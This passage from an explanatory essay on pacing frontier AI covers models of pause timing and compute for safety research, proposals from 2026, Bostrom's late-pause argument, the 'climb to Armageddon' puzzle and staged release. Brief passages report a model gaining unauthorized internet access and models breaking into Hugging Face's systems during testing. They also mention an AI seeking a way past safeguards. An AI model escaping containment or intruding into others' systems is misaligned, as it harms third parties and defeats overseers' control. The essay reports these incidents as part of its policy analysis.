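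The 18-month timetable assumes that AI speeds up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this speedup could stall even after AI can automate research, for example because experiments need more computing power than companies have. Gan also tried a 36-month timetable, and nearly all his comparisons between policies gave the same result as before. A more serious problem is that early safety research may not apply to later systems. If half of what researchers learned became useless as AI advanced, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for the policy to work.

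Some measures reduce the risk without delaying AI progress. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the start. In the same scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent while every advance arrives on time. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

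### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to Pace the US Frontier*, which lists four ways for the government to slow the leading companies. The table gives Gan's description of the paper's example of each, and what an inspector would have to check. The last column shows how the chance of catastrophe changed when Gan tested similar rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. He adjusted the settings, so the rules he tested don't exactly match the examples.

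| Option | Example | What an inspector must check | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving AI | All computing power serves customers | That nobody is training or improving models | Falls by 21 to 68 if the freed computing power goes to safety research instead |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | What each computer is doing | Falls by 15 to 71 |
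| Older models for AI research | Nine months behind the best model | Which model the researchers use | Between a fall of 36 and a rise of 12 |
| Maximum risk | 1 percent a month for each company | The risk itself | Between a fall of 74 and a rise of 24 |

The maximum-risk rule can increase the danger because it slows companies down late, when their systems are most dangerous to operate. If safety research then achieves little, the delay mainly adds state hazard. The limit also allows a high total risk. Three companies that each ran a risk of 1 percent a month for 30 months would together have a cumulative hazard of 0.9, or a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. Under Gan's policy the risk is much lower because the companies stay well below the limit most of the time.

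Rules that fix how companies use their computing power are easier to check than limits on risk, but inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Gan notes that if safety research is less productive than assumed, fixing its share of computing power leads to more risk, whereas limiting risk leads to more delay. At half the assumed productivity, staying within the risk limit would delay development by 25 months, long enough for a rival to overtake.

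The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. With four months to spare instead of 12, Gan's scenario would allow 22 months in total, and safety research would have to be at least 78 percent as productive as assumed, instead of 57 percent. Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline, but a real rival might respond to a pause by slowing down too or by speeding up.

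Dario Amodei of Anthropic also supports slowing down. According to Gan, Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slower progress could give researchers another year or two for safety research and testing, and that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If that is right, waiting is more useful now than it used to be, but a regulator would still have to judge whether the research is productive enough.

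In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, except that it restricts how capable AI becomes rather than how widely people use it.

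Any such limit needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He expected a limit based on it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and could make it much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

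Governments might impose limits instead of leaving companies to agree on them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In Gan's scenario, the whole dangerous stage takes 18 months at full speed, so a law with that delay would have to pass well before the danger is obvious.

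OpenAI has already paused some of its own work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the systems that contain them.

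An 11-day pause is long enough to close a known gap but not to do much research. At the rate Gan assumes, 11 days spent only on safety research would reduce later danger by about 8 percent. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and resume. These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop training quickly, but little evidence about whether it would accept a delay that let a competitor overtake it.

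### When to pause

Under Gan's policy, companies do safety research first and then develop AI at full speed. Bostrom instead recommends developing AI quickly until it is nearly ready to deploy and then pausing briefly. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom argues that researchers can make much faster progress once they have the system they are trying to make safe. Before that, they can study only weaker models and guess which results will carry over. Afterward, they can test the system itself and use it in the research. He expects very fast progress for some weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. After that, most of the easier problems would be solved, while people would still be dying of diseases that the system might help to cure. In his models, the best pause after the system is ready therefore often lasts between a few months and a few years.

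Someone who also cares about future generations would usually accept a longer pause than is optimal in these models. They could still prefer to pause late, because that preference depends on when safety research is most productive.

Gan finds that if safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause is at the very beginning. If the research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early results stop being useful, the best time to start is just over nine months into the 18-month stage.

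Gan's scenario also shows how easily a company could pause too late. Progress speeds up so much that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If a company planned to pause near the end but took three months to agree that the time had come, it would already have run most of the risk. Bostrom's advice therefore works only if companies agree in advance on what will trigger the pause.

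Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. Development may move to secret projects or to less careful countries. If the rules exempt military work, more of the research may go into weapons. A government might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

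Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading company alone avoids many of these problems, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But this limits the pause to the length of the company's lead, which he puts at a few months at most. A longer pause would require competitors or governments to cooperate, which makes the other problems more likely.

Even a well-run pause may lead to a sudden jump afterwards, because companies keep buying computers while they wait. This jump can reduce risk in Gan's model, where a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. But Gan assumes that haste doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the jump could increase the risk, as Bostrom fears.

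### Does safety work only postpone a larger failure?

Some philosophers doubt that making AI partly safer helps. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her is a mistake. They argue that AI safety measures are also a mistake if a serious failure is certain, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and the measures delay the first failure.

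Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the conclusion seems wrong although each step looks plausible. An example shows which step matters most. Suppose AI passes through three levels of power, and people stop developing it after the first failure. A failure costs 1 at the lowest level, 10 at the middle level and 100 at the highest. Without safety measures, the chance of failure is 50 percent at each of the first two levels, and failure is certain at the top. The expected loss is

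0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 28.

If safety measures cut the chance of failure to 20 percent at the first two levels but have no effect at the top level, the expected loss rises to about 66, because AI is more likely to reach the top. If they also cut the chance of failure at the top to 20 percent, the expected loss falls to about 15. The argument therefore holds only if failure at the top level remains certain or very likely.

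Cappelen and colleagues think it will. They argue that people, who make mistakes, have to design and operate every safeguard, and that safety needs precise control, whereas almost any use of great power can do damage. Their argument is a version of the claim that harming is easier than benefiting, and it has the same weakness, because independent safeguards can make a system far more reliable than any of its parts. The argument is stronger if an AI system is deliberately looking for a way past every safeguard.

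The example also assumes that people stop after a small failure. If they would continue anyway, preventing the small failure saves lives without making the later one worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn enough from early failures to prevent later ones. But if people learn so little, there is also less reason to let the early failures happen.

The argument is a fair warning about safety measures that mainly make people confident enough to build something more dangerous. It applies less well to limits on capability, which restrict how dangerous systems become, or to measures that reduce the damage when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues reply that limiting damage also depends on fallible people and may be impossible after a large enough disaster. These difficulties are a reason to practise limiting damage on small failures first.

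### Preparing for fast harm

Staged release, early access for defenders and rehearsed shutdowns address fast-moving harm more directly than slower development does, because they limit how far harm can spread or help people respond faster.

Staged release means giving a system to a small group before everyone else gets it. The stages have to be further apart than the time it takes to notice a problem. Suppose each stage reaches ten times as many people as the one before, the stages are 30 days apart, and a dangerous fault takes just over 60 days to notice. By then the company has completed two more stages, and the faulty system has reached 100 times as many people as were in the first group. If the stages are 90 days apart, only the first group has the system when the fault is noticed.

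The first group also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If the fault harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. A trial with 30,000 people has a 95 percent chance. Starting with a limited group still allows the learning through use that Gans describes, but limits how many people bear the risk.

A rollout can also be staged by possible damage instead of by number of users. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping a new technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the danger looks low enough, while other industries use it freely. They show that a uniform tax can't do this if the most harmful uses cost the companies behind them the least, since those companies would still adopt first.

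Staged release does little against harm that spreads beyond the people using the system, such as an engineered disease. It also doesn't help if a model causes harm during testing, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Early access gives defenders a strong model before attackers have anything similar. Organizations take around 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers are using. At that rate, 55 days of early access would leave half of the flaws open, and 110 days would leave a quarter. If AI helped organizations repair half every two weeks, a quarter would remain after 28 days. The advantage ends when attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, which may take only months, since open-weight models are not far behind the leading ones.

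Even a shutdown as fast as OpenAI's may have to wait for an order, and an employee who isn't sure they have the authority could take hours to give one. A rehearsal can establish who decides, what evidence they need and whether the equipment works. It can also show customers what they would lose. A hospital that relies on AI to schedule surgeries needs another way to schedule them, or its managers will resist a shutdown even when the danger is real.

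Keeping alternatives available can also justify faster adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half the industries using the new technology can't switch back after a disaster, and full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6 percent growth. If only one in ten couldn't switch back, full adoption would take about 22 years in the same model. Practising a shutdown uses resources each time, but it could let people use AI sooner where they can still do without it.
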